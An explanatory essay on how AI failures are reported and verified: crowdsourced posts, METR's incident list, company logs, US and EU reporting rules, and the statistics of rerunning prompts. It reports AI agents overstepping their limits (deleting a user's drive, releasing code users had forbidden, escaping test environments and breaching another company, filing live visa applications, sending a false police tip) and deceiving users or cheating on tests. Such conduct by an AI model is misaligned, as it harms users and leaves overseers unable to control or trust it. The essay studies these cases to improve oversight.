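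The share of failures that people post is just as uncertain. People are more likely to post about a deleted photo collection than about a file that an agent failed to save. The search added to this bias by looking for words of alarm and suspicion, so it would easily miss a calm post saying that an assistant had skipped a step. Software developers posted most of the observatory's cases in 2026, and developers who work under confidentiality rules often can't post. For these reasons, the researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. They are probably right, but under-reporting affects a trend only if the share of incidents that go unreported changes over time.

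Publicity can change it. Removing duplicates turns 112 posts about the deleted emails into one incident, but it can't remove posts by people who read the story, recognised something similar in their own work and described it for the first time. Those reports may all be true. Drug regulators face the same problem after a safety scare, and the PRR does not correct for it. In the Product A example, suppose a widely shared post about the wrong dose prompts 30 more users to report the same error. Dose errors then make up 42 of 430 reports, and the PRR rises from 3 to almost 10, although Product A has not changed.

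Counts also lose their qualifications when others repeat them. The OECD's monitor filed the whole July total as one incident, with an AI-generated explanation for doing so. Its entry describes the harms as "direct and significant" and includes injury to people among them, while the observatory itself thought most cases did no significant harm.

### How good is the comparison with medicine?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme. In both, nobody can guarantee that each report is reliable, but the reports are useful together. The comparison is a fair defence of collecting unverified reports, but the Yellow Card scheme has several advantages. People report through a dedicated channel, and the MHRA can contact them. The scheme covers every kind of reaction, which provides the background reports needed to calculate a proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Regulators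 can also use prescription records to estimate roughly how many people took a medicine.

The observatory has only its instructions to the scoring model to guard against misleading posts. The paper identifies four ways a post could mislead: a faked transcript, an exaggerated description, an ordinary error that looks like scheming, and a laboratory experiment that looks like real use. For each, the prompt tells the model what to mark down or flag. The model should choose the lower of two scores when unsure, assume an ordinary error when in doubt, give no credit for a user's alarmed tone, and score a post 0 if it has neither a screenshot nor a chat link.

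These rules are sensible, but they all depend on one model's reading of a post, so a skilful fake could satisfy all of them. The researchers accept that some of their incidents may be inauthentic, and suggest contacting the poster when a use of the data requires more certainty. They also recommend combining public transcripts with experiments, companies' internal monitoring and reports to regulators, rather than relying on transcripts alone.

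Scheming and malfunction are harder to tell apart. When an agent deletes files it should have kept, it may have misunderstood the request or lost track of an instruction. Most of the study's more damaging cases are of this kind. Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive after a request to clear a cache, and Claude Code destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that limited ability may explain such harms better than a hidden goal does. Some other cases rest on the reasoning a model displays before it answers, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.

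An agent's motive matters less for a database of failures than for research on scheming. A user whose photographs were deleted has suffered the same loss whatever the motive, and a record could describe the deletion without explaining why it happened. If the observatory counted observable actions, such as deleting files without permission or reporting work that the agent had not done, and left motive to experiments, its count would be harder to dispute.

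Pooled posts are most useful for showing that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory and for suggesting what to test next. One authentic, well-documented case is enough for the first purpose. As an example of the second, the study found many reports of coding agents that released code after users had forbidden it. The researchers suggest that training a model to write code may give it something like a goal of finishing the job, whatever the restrictions. The posts could not settle whether this is true, but they may have led more people to ask. An experiment could test it by giving coding models and general models the same restriction and comparing how often each breaks it.

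A sudden rise in reports can be useful in the same way. If reports of one product deleting files tripled in a week, the maker could check its logs and other users could make backups before anyone knew the true rate. A false alarm would waste a few hours of investigation. Claiming that one company's model is more dangerous than another's would require much better data.

### METR's hand-picked list

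METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, collects incidents in almost the opposite way. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 entries, each a case in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. They come from a few well-documented sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (safety reports on its models) | 21 |
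| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR chose its own 18 cases because they seemed interesting after a quick review. It had found more than 100 successful solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating. For the public cases, an AI agent searched company documents, and METR included every individual incident described in enough detail. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

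METR scores how far the agent went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this, rather than how convincing the evidence is. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

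The observatory lacks a full record of what the agent did in most of its cases, because a screenshot on X rarely includes one. METR has complete transcripts of its own tests, so its list is better for studying how an agent misbehaves and which safeguards would stop it.

The list is useless for measuring trends, and METR doesn't present it as a count of how often agents misbehave. Almost half of the entries come from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave most, since a company that published nothing would contribute no named cases. The observatory, by contrast, can pick up failures that a company has missed or would prefer not to discuss, if a user notices and posts them.

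Many of the company reports describe incidents only briefly, which makes their severity hard to judge. METR also warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies did not detect or did not disclose.

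## The case for relying on the companies that hold the logs

An engineer at the company could probably find out in an afternoon why Product A gave fewer wrong doses on 17 March than on 3 March, a question the two users could argue about for months. Some people therefore want companies to be required to report failures, and investigators to start from company records instead of screenshots. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass note that the organisations that develop and deploy frontier systems (the most advanced ones) already have much of the information needed to manage the risks. They want those organisations to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

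### What a company can look up

Companies differ in what they keep and for how long. This is what full records could add to the user's report in the invented example:

| Question | User's report | Full company records |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | The label in the menu | The exact version, and any switch between models |
| What text did the model receive? | The user's own words | Those words plus the system prompt, memory and standing instructions |
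| Which settings and server? | Usually unknown | Temperature, thinking time, machine and software build |
| Did it look anything up? | Usually yes or no | The search and the pages it returned |
| How often does it fail? | 6 of 10 | The answers to every similar question from every user |
| Did anyone come to harm? | What the parent did and how the child fared | Only what the user typed afterwards |

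Product A's answers to other people may be the most valuable item. The two users made 20 runs between them. If 1,000 people a day asked Product A about teaspoons (another invented figure), the company would have about 14,000 answers from the same fortnight and could plot the daily share that were wrong. A sharp fall in that share on the day of a model update would be good evidence that the update fixed the error. To count these answers, though, the company would have to search private conversations.

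For Product B, the records are split. The first developer may have the request that reached its model and the reply that left, unless its contract with the app's maker says that it keeps neither. Only the app's maker knows what the user typed before the app reworked it, and what appeared on the screen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) heard about such problems at a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, as areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for advanced AI.)

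Company records also cover failures that no user could report. A model can misbehave during training, in a test, or while the company's staff are using it, and the first outsider to notice may be whoever is affected.

### GovAI's criticism of the reporting rules

That happened several times in 2026. AI agents got out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and in one case OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September, uses these incidents to test the reporting rules in US states and the EU. It finds three weaknesses:

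- **Discovery.** The public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' own announcements, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. Kara takes this as a sign that the mandatory rules have important gaps.
- **Independent investigation.** Some incidents led to voluntary investigations with concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation.
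- **Shared learning.** The EU rules do not make developers routinely share their lessons with the rest of the industry, so a second company could repeat the first one's mistake.

The brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
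4. Require more reliable agent attribution, so that investigators can tell which agent did what.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe-harbour arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry hears the lessons.

GovAI designed these for agents that break into things, and most would do little for a parent who was told a wrong dose. The fifth, a rule that companies preserve their logs, would help more, because a report dated 3 March is much easier to check if the company still has its log from that day. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which failures will matter. But companies would keep more private conversations for longer, including some that users would rather delete. The rule could limit this by covering technical details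 for everyone and full conversations only after someone has reported a problem.

The sixth recommendation addresses the fear of liability that McGregor believes keeps companies silent. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that a candid report could help prosecutors and regulators as well as plaintiffs. Safe harbour would make candid reporting less risky, but if it were too generous, a company could escape responsibility for a harm by reporting it promptly.

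### What companies must report now

Existing duties fall on companies, and the thresholds differ enormously. Suppose that the child in the example took the triple dose and fell ill:

| Rules | What counts | Would the child's illness count? | Can the public start the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", including death or serious harm to a person's health | Possibly, if the illness was serious | Not directly; people can complain about breaches of the Act |
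| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | No | Yes, but only for critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | Very unlikely, since the Act is aimed at critical harms | The duty to report falls on developers |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | "Control incidents" and near misses | No | Affected third parties should have a way to tell the company |

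The EU's definition is the broadest in covering harm to individuals. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, must report such incidents without undue delay. The serious poisoning of one child could qualify, but the wrong answer alone would not, even if thousands of people read it. The Act separately requires incident reporting for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, but a general chatbot is not usually in that class.

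California's threshold is far higher. SB 53 covers four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get round controls. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm to 51 children in 51 separate homes would probably not meet that definition. GovAI reports that Californian officials said even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold.

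Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a reporting mechanism that the public can use. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it could lawfully ignore a parent's report of the medicine error.

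Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Ziosi and colleagues still want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they count the sorting of incident reports among the early choices that will shape the system for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

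New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the law defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, and creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

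The federal government has moved quickly since October, but without binding rules. Early that month, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website instead of a practice copy. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to report and remedy such behaviour at once. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a reporting system for the companies. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), and it did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

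A day later, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent seriously oversteps its operator's limits although nobody told it to. The definition would cover the visa applications but not the medicine error, because in that case Product A did what the user asked and did it badly. It would also exclude the variation in which a stranger hides text in a web page, since the agencies treat actions that result from planted instructions as instructed.

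The agencies want developers to open "inbound reporting channels" for affected third parties and to work with independent auditors. Both practices could still help people outside the companies. On 3 December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). An auditor with access to the logs could check a company's public account of a failure against them.

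Congress may replace some of this with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI proposals, one still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None has passed, and most of the strongest one's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

For now, an ordinary user can send a report to California's emergency office, complain to a European authority about a breach of the AI Act, or write to the company, but none of these would oblige anyone to look up what Product A did on 3 March.

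### Companies choose what to look for and what to tell

A log is useful only if someone reads it. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and contacted the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, puts no limit on that period and can even reward a company for not looking very hard.

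User reports can help companies find failures faster. A company with millions of conversations may never examine its model's answers about teaspoons, but it knows where to look if a user posts the exact prompt and time. Companies are better placed than users to explain a failure, but they don't have the same advantage in finding one, and the voluntary channels for reporting failures to them are patchy.

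Where no law applies, companies also decide what counts as an incident. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in September OpenAI wrote its own framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend) and disclosed six more incidents. This is better than disclosing nothing, but an outsider can't tell whether those six were all of the incidents, the worst ones or the easiest to explain.

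Companies share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it would not cover a wrong dose of children's medicine. The institute also found it unclear exactly how companies use the agreement.

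The industry's definitions also leave users out. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government authority. It names industry, researchers and government as the key actors in information sharing, its term for a looser exchange. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes users and victims among those who can report.

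Matias and Zhang, who study technology and public policy, argue that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. Investigators should therefore trust logs of which server ran and which file an agent deleted more than the model's explanation of why it acted.

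### Small failures, and models with no provider

High thresholds are sensible because they keep an emergency office from being overwhelmed by reports of every wrong answer, as software maintainers are by AI-written bug reports. But the thresholds measure the size of a single event, and consumer products can do a lot of damage through many small ones. A tripled dose given to one child in each of a thousand homes is a serious public-health problem, and California's definition would probably miss all thousand cases.

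Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on how independently they act, where people use them and which tools they have. A small model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a large one that can only chat.

Matias and Zhang's most damaging objection to relying on logs concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a parent runs such a model on a home computer and asks it about teaspoons, the developer never sees the question and has nothing to report. The same is true of deliberate misuse. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm. They want reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain, which would include businesses that build open models into products.

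Relying on a provider's logs would help where there is a provider. When a user runs an open model on their own machine, the only log is on that machine, if the software saved one. But the user can name the exact model file that produced the wrong answer, and anyone else can download the same file, apply the same settings and try again years later, since no company can quietly change it. This largely removes the need for a provider's log when checking whether a prompt still fails, but rerunning the prompt doesn't show how many other people got the same answer.

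### Combining company, voluntary and public reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that no single kind of reporting would be enough. It compares reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In transport, investigation boards look for root causes and recommend safety measures based on them. In cybersecurity, the US government had moved from voluntary standards towards mandatory reporting in selected areas.

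They propose three routes under one set of minimum requirements:

| Route | Who reports | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Organisations that the rules cover | Certain incidents, in good time |
| Voluntary | Individuals and groups, under clear guidelines | Incidents outside the mandatory rules |
| Citizen | The public, journalists and watchdogs | Anything that they notice and document |

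All the reports would go to an independent body, such as a government agency or a professional association. A standard classification would make them comparable, and a separate agency would investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase also suggest collecting technical details automatically, so that the reports depend less on what a company chooses to write down. When they wrote in March 2024, they could find no significant US legislation on AI incident reporting. The state laws have since made some reporting mandatory.

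A cheaper alternative is a single voluntary hub. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggested that NIST run one for companies, researchers and the public, for $10–25 million a year. The hub's form would require very little information but allow as much detail as possible, and people could share their names with only the hub's staff. They chose NIST partly because it does not enforce rules, so companies would have less to fear from it. But the companies with the most to hide could still stay away, and the hub would have no power to demand their logs.

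CSET's scheme is more promising for user failure reports because it puts the public's observations and the companies' duties in one system. It would work best if a citizen's report could require the company to do something modest, such as preserve the matching log for six months. The parent would supply the prompt, the time and what happened to the child. Nobody would have to decide straight away whether the case was serious, and an investigator who took it up in May could still find out which model, instructions and server produced the wrong dose on 3 March. The duty would need limits, since people could file thousands of false reports to force a company to keep data. It also would not help with a model that runs on the parent's own computer.

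## How many runs show that a failure is real?

Anyone without access to Product A's logs has to check a reported failure by asking Product A the same question again. One run can prove that a failure happened, but other claims need more runs than most people would guess.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

The main cause is sampling, the random draw of each token. With the invented scores from the first section, Product A's model gives the wrong answer, 15, in about 40% of runs at temperature 1. At that rate, about 90% of ten-run tests would have between 2 and 6 wrong answers. The first user's 6 wrong answers and the second user's 2 could therefore both come from a product that hadn't changed.

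Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) begins its explanation with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But adding the two 4s together first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but their totals can still depend on the order. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

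Thinking Machines found that when a language model runs, the order of the sums varies because of other users' requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip does many sums in parallel and adds up the results as they arrive. That does not happen when a language model runs, and a chip that repeats the same multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result.

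To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which may explain why providers don't switch it on for everyone.

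These rounding differences matter most when the model gives substantial probability to more than one token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes, and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but almost none near 0 or 1. Probabilities from commercial services also vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" repeatedly over two weeks, and the returned probabilities fluctuated between identical requests. Product A's probabilities for 5 and 15 fall between 0.2 and 0.8, so its failure rate could shift slightly with server load.

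Repeated answers to the same prompt differ in wording much more often than in correctness. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran the same prompts 20 or 30 times on two older models. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs, or about seven different texts in 30 runs. At temperature 0.7 it was 99%. This measure counts any change of wording, so "5 ml" and "It's 5 ml" would be two answers.

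Studies that score answers as right or wrong disagree about how much results vary between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which accuracy on the same tests moved by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 repeat a task covering 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. A user failure report is about an individual answer, which can change between runs even when the average is steady.

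### What developers can still control

In November 2023, OpenAI gave developers a "seed", a number that makes a model's random draws repeatable. OpenAI (2023) said that if the seed, the other settings and the system fingerprint matched, outputs would "mostly be identical". OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning developers should no longer rely on them.

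Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still lists a seed, but promises only a best effort and describes answers at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic". Microsoft offers its seed as a preview feature and warns that requests with a higher length limit are generally less repeatable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* keeps the company's restriction on temperature. Anthropic says that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the older models that accepted it.

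Developers are therefore increasingly in the same position as chat users, who can only repeat the prompt and count the failures. If a product were fully repeatable, either everyone who typed the exact prompt would get the answer 15 or nobody would. Repeated testing would still be needed, because a slightly different wording might reverse the result. When Nicholson replaced words with synonyms at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini's share of distinct answers rose from 24% to 57%.

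### What ten runs can show

A failure rate from ten runs is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit a count reasonably well. If p is the share of runs that failed, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the range are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 31% to 83% for the first user's 6 of 10 and about 6% to 51% for the second user's 2 of 10. A constant rate of 40% would be well inside both ranges.

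Fisher's exact test measures how likely a gap at least this large would be if the date made no difference. The two users got 8 wrong answers in 20 runs. Those 8 could be arranged among the runs in 125,970 equally likely ways, and in 10,695 of them, or 8.5%, at least 6 of the wrong answers fall on 3 March. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles the figure, giving a p-value of about 0.17. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

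The same percentages are much more convincing with more runs (all figures invented):

| Runs on each date | Wrong on 3 March (95% range) | Wrong on 17 March (95% range) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 (31–83%) | 2 (6–51%) | 0.17 |
| 20 | 12 (39–78%) | 4 (8–42%) | 0.02 |
| 100 | 60 (50–69%) | 20 (13–29%) | Below 0.000001 |

So the users' results don't show whether Product A improved. Even if the true failure rate had fallen from 60% to 20%, ten runs on each date would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. With 30 runs on each date, the chance would be roughly 80%.

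Comparing products has the same problem. Comparing Product A's 6 failures in 10 runs with Product C's 1 in 10 gives a p-value of about 0.06, and comparing Product B's 5 in 10 with Product C's 1 gives 0.14. The four sets of results can also be paired in six ways, and someone who looks at all six and reports the widest gap is more likely to be reporting a chance difference than the p-value suggests. The 6 in 10 may also overstate the failure rate, because people tend to post their more striking results, and reruns will then usually show fewer failures.

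A second tester may also miss a real failure completely. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, a tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) runs, rounded up:

| True failure rate | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | 4 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
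| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

If Product A failed 1% of the time, nine out of ten testers who each tried ten runs would see nothing wrong.

A few reruns without a failure are only weak evidence that the failure is rare. As a rule of thumb, if none of n runs fails, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. That limit is 3% after 100 runs but 30% after ten (the exact figure for ten is 26%).

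Companies that set a minimum success rate for reports should allow for chance variation. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts certain attacks only if they work at least half the time. An attack that works 60% of the time would succeed fewer than 5 times in 17% of ten-run checks, and the finder would lose the reward through bad luck.

These calculations assume that each run is independent and has the same chance of failing. Ten runs from one account in five minutes may all reach the same faulty server, or a memory feature may carry the first wrong answer into later conversations. The ten results would then provide less information than single runs by ten different people. Runs spread over several weeks may not have the same chance of failing, because the product may change in the meantime.

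Anyone with API access can repeat a prompt many times quickly. For *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), researchers made 200 calls to each of several models within three minutes on 1 September 2026. Each call started a new conversation, and the researchers recorded the model name that each service returned. Typing the medicine question 299 times into a chat window would take most of a day, so ordinary users will rarely do it. An API test is quicker, but it tests only the model and not Product A's harness.

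### The car wash question

In February 2026, a single user's report led to an unusually large set of reruns. A Mastodon user named Kevin told four assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News and that a programmer published a test suite based on the question.

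Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test by Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Opper asked each of the 53 models the car wash question once and then ten more times, with no system prompt and a forced choice between "walk" and "drive".

| Model | First run | Correct in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Claude Opus 4.6 | Right | 10 |
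| GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning | Right | 8 |
| GPT-5 | Right | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Right | 5 |
| Sonar Pro | Right | 4 |
| Sonar | Right | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | Wrong | 6 |
| Nine other models | Wrong | 1 to 4 |
| The remaining 32 models | Wrong | 0 |

After one run, 11 models shared first place. After ten, only five of them had a perfect score, and Sonar had dropped to joint last. GLM-4.7 failed the first run but ranked ninth after ten, ahead of three models that had passed the first. A buyer who chose a model based on the single run could easily have picked one that was usually wrong.

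The single run was nevertheless a good guide to the group as a whole. In that run, 11 of the 53 models answered correctly (21%), and in the later runs, 106 of 530 answers were correct (20%). Running each model once is an efficient way to estimate how common an error is across many models, but a poor way to judge any one of them. Likewise, reports from a thousand users with one run each can establish a product's overall failure rate well, provided that the users report their successes too.

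Ten runs are still too few for some of Wunderlich's conclusions. He calls the five models with perfect scores the only reliable ones, but a model that fails 10% of the time would get 10 out of 10 in 35% of tests. Comparing 10 correct answers with 8 gives a p-value of 0.47. He also compares GPT-5's score of 7 out of 10 with the answers of 10,000 people to the same question, 71.5% of whom chose to drive. The human figure is precise to about one percentage point, but GPT-5's true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

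Sonar searches the web by default before answering, as *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* notes, so different search results may also explain its later failures. In its one correct run, it argued that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking because walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. In the later runs, it made much the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. A test that checks only the final answer would count the first run as a success despite its reasoning.

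Jo used 20 runs per condition to find out why an interview-coaching app answered the question correctly when the chatbots didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with no system prompt, 6 of 20 when the prompt gave facts about the user and the car, and 17 of 20 when the prompt instead told it to state the situation and the task before answering. The difference between 6 and 17 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

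Adding the user's details to the second prompt raised the score from 17 to 19, and also adding retrieved background raised it to 20. Jo concludes that the user's details contributed twice as much as the background, but the gains were only two runs and one run. The p-value for the difference between 17 and 19 is about 0.6.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same kind of instruction alone on Sonnet 4.6. The model scored 20 of 20, so the test was extended to 100 runs, and the model scored 100 of 100. The extra runs lowered the highest plausible failure rate from about 14% to 3%, but the paper goes too far in calling this perfect accuracy.

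Testers also have to define a failure before they count. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive", found both in every answer that discussed the options, and scored every condition zero. A program that searched Product A's answers for "15" would make a similar mistake with "5 ml, not 15 ml". *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out that multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter. However, few users write their questions that way.

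### Repeating a test and varying it

More runs of one prompt improve the estimate for that prompt only. In the Opper test, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B answered correctly once in ten runs. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested a model of the same name with six phrasings of the question and a distance of 100 metres, and the model correctly preferred driving in all six. The other six models in that study preferred walking every time. The two tests differed in wording, distance and method, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Either test alone would have given a misleading picture of how GPT-OSS handles the question in general.

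That study also measured each model's preference without reruns, by reading its token probabilities. The models that preferred walking had average log-odds between 2.2, or about 9 to 1 in favour of walking, and 13.8, or about a million to one. At 13.8, no realistic number of reruns would turn up a correct answer. This method needs access to the probabilities, which chat products don't give their users.

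Changing the prompt can also suggest why a model fails. When the researchers hid or contradicted the distance, every model shifted towards recommending driving. This fits the explanation in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) that the stated distance distracts models from the unstated need to bring the car. For the medicine error, a tester could ask about two teaspoons, a tablespoon, or a teaspoon of cooking oil. If Product A fails on all of them, the problem is much broader than one prompt.

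In the older case of Twitter's image cropping, testing different photographs mattered more than repeating the same test. In September 2020, users noticed that the automatic previews of tall pictures seemed to favour white faces. In the best-known trial, the programmer Tony Arcieri placed photographs of Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a tall image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Running the same image again would have added nothing, because the software normally cropped it the same way each time, so users needed to try other photographs to see whether they gave the same result.

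The researcher Vinay Prabhu tried 92 pairs of faces, and Twitter's image preview showed the white face in 40 and the Black face in 52. The Wilson interval for the white share is 34% to 54%, which is compatible with no bias. Twitter then ran a much larger test on random pairs of celebrity photographs. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reports that the results departed from an even split by about 4 percentage points in favour of white people and 8 in favour of women.

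The users had therefore noticed a real bias, but it was much smaller than the viral examples suggested. Prabhu's trial was careful but too small to detect the bias, because measuring a share to within 4 percentage points takes about 600 pairs. Twitter had far more photographs and direct access to the software, but it ran the larger test only after users complained publicly.

### Failures that nobody can repeat

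A rule that requires others to reproduce a failure will discard some of the failures that matter most. For example, if Product A tripled the correct dose in one run out of 10,000 and parents asked it a thousand dosing questions a day, one of them would read a tripled dose about every ten days. A tester would need almost 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error once. If a child fell ill, the parent's report would be true, but almost everyone who reran the question would get the right answer.

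This is a good reason not to require repetition before recording severe failures. But reruns would also fail to show the problem if the user had misread the answer, edited the screenshot or left out part of the conversation. When the alleged failure is rare enough, more runs can't distinguish a real failure from a mistaken or misleading report. The case then depends on the original record, the company's logs, or evidence of what happened to the child. A database can reasonably accept a severe failure that no rerun has reproduced, but its maintainers should then check more carefully whether the record is genuine.

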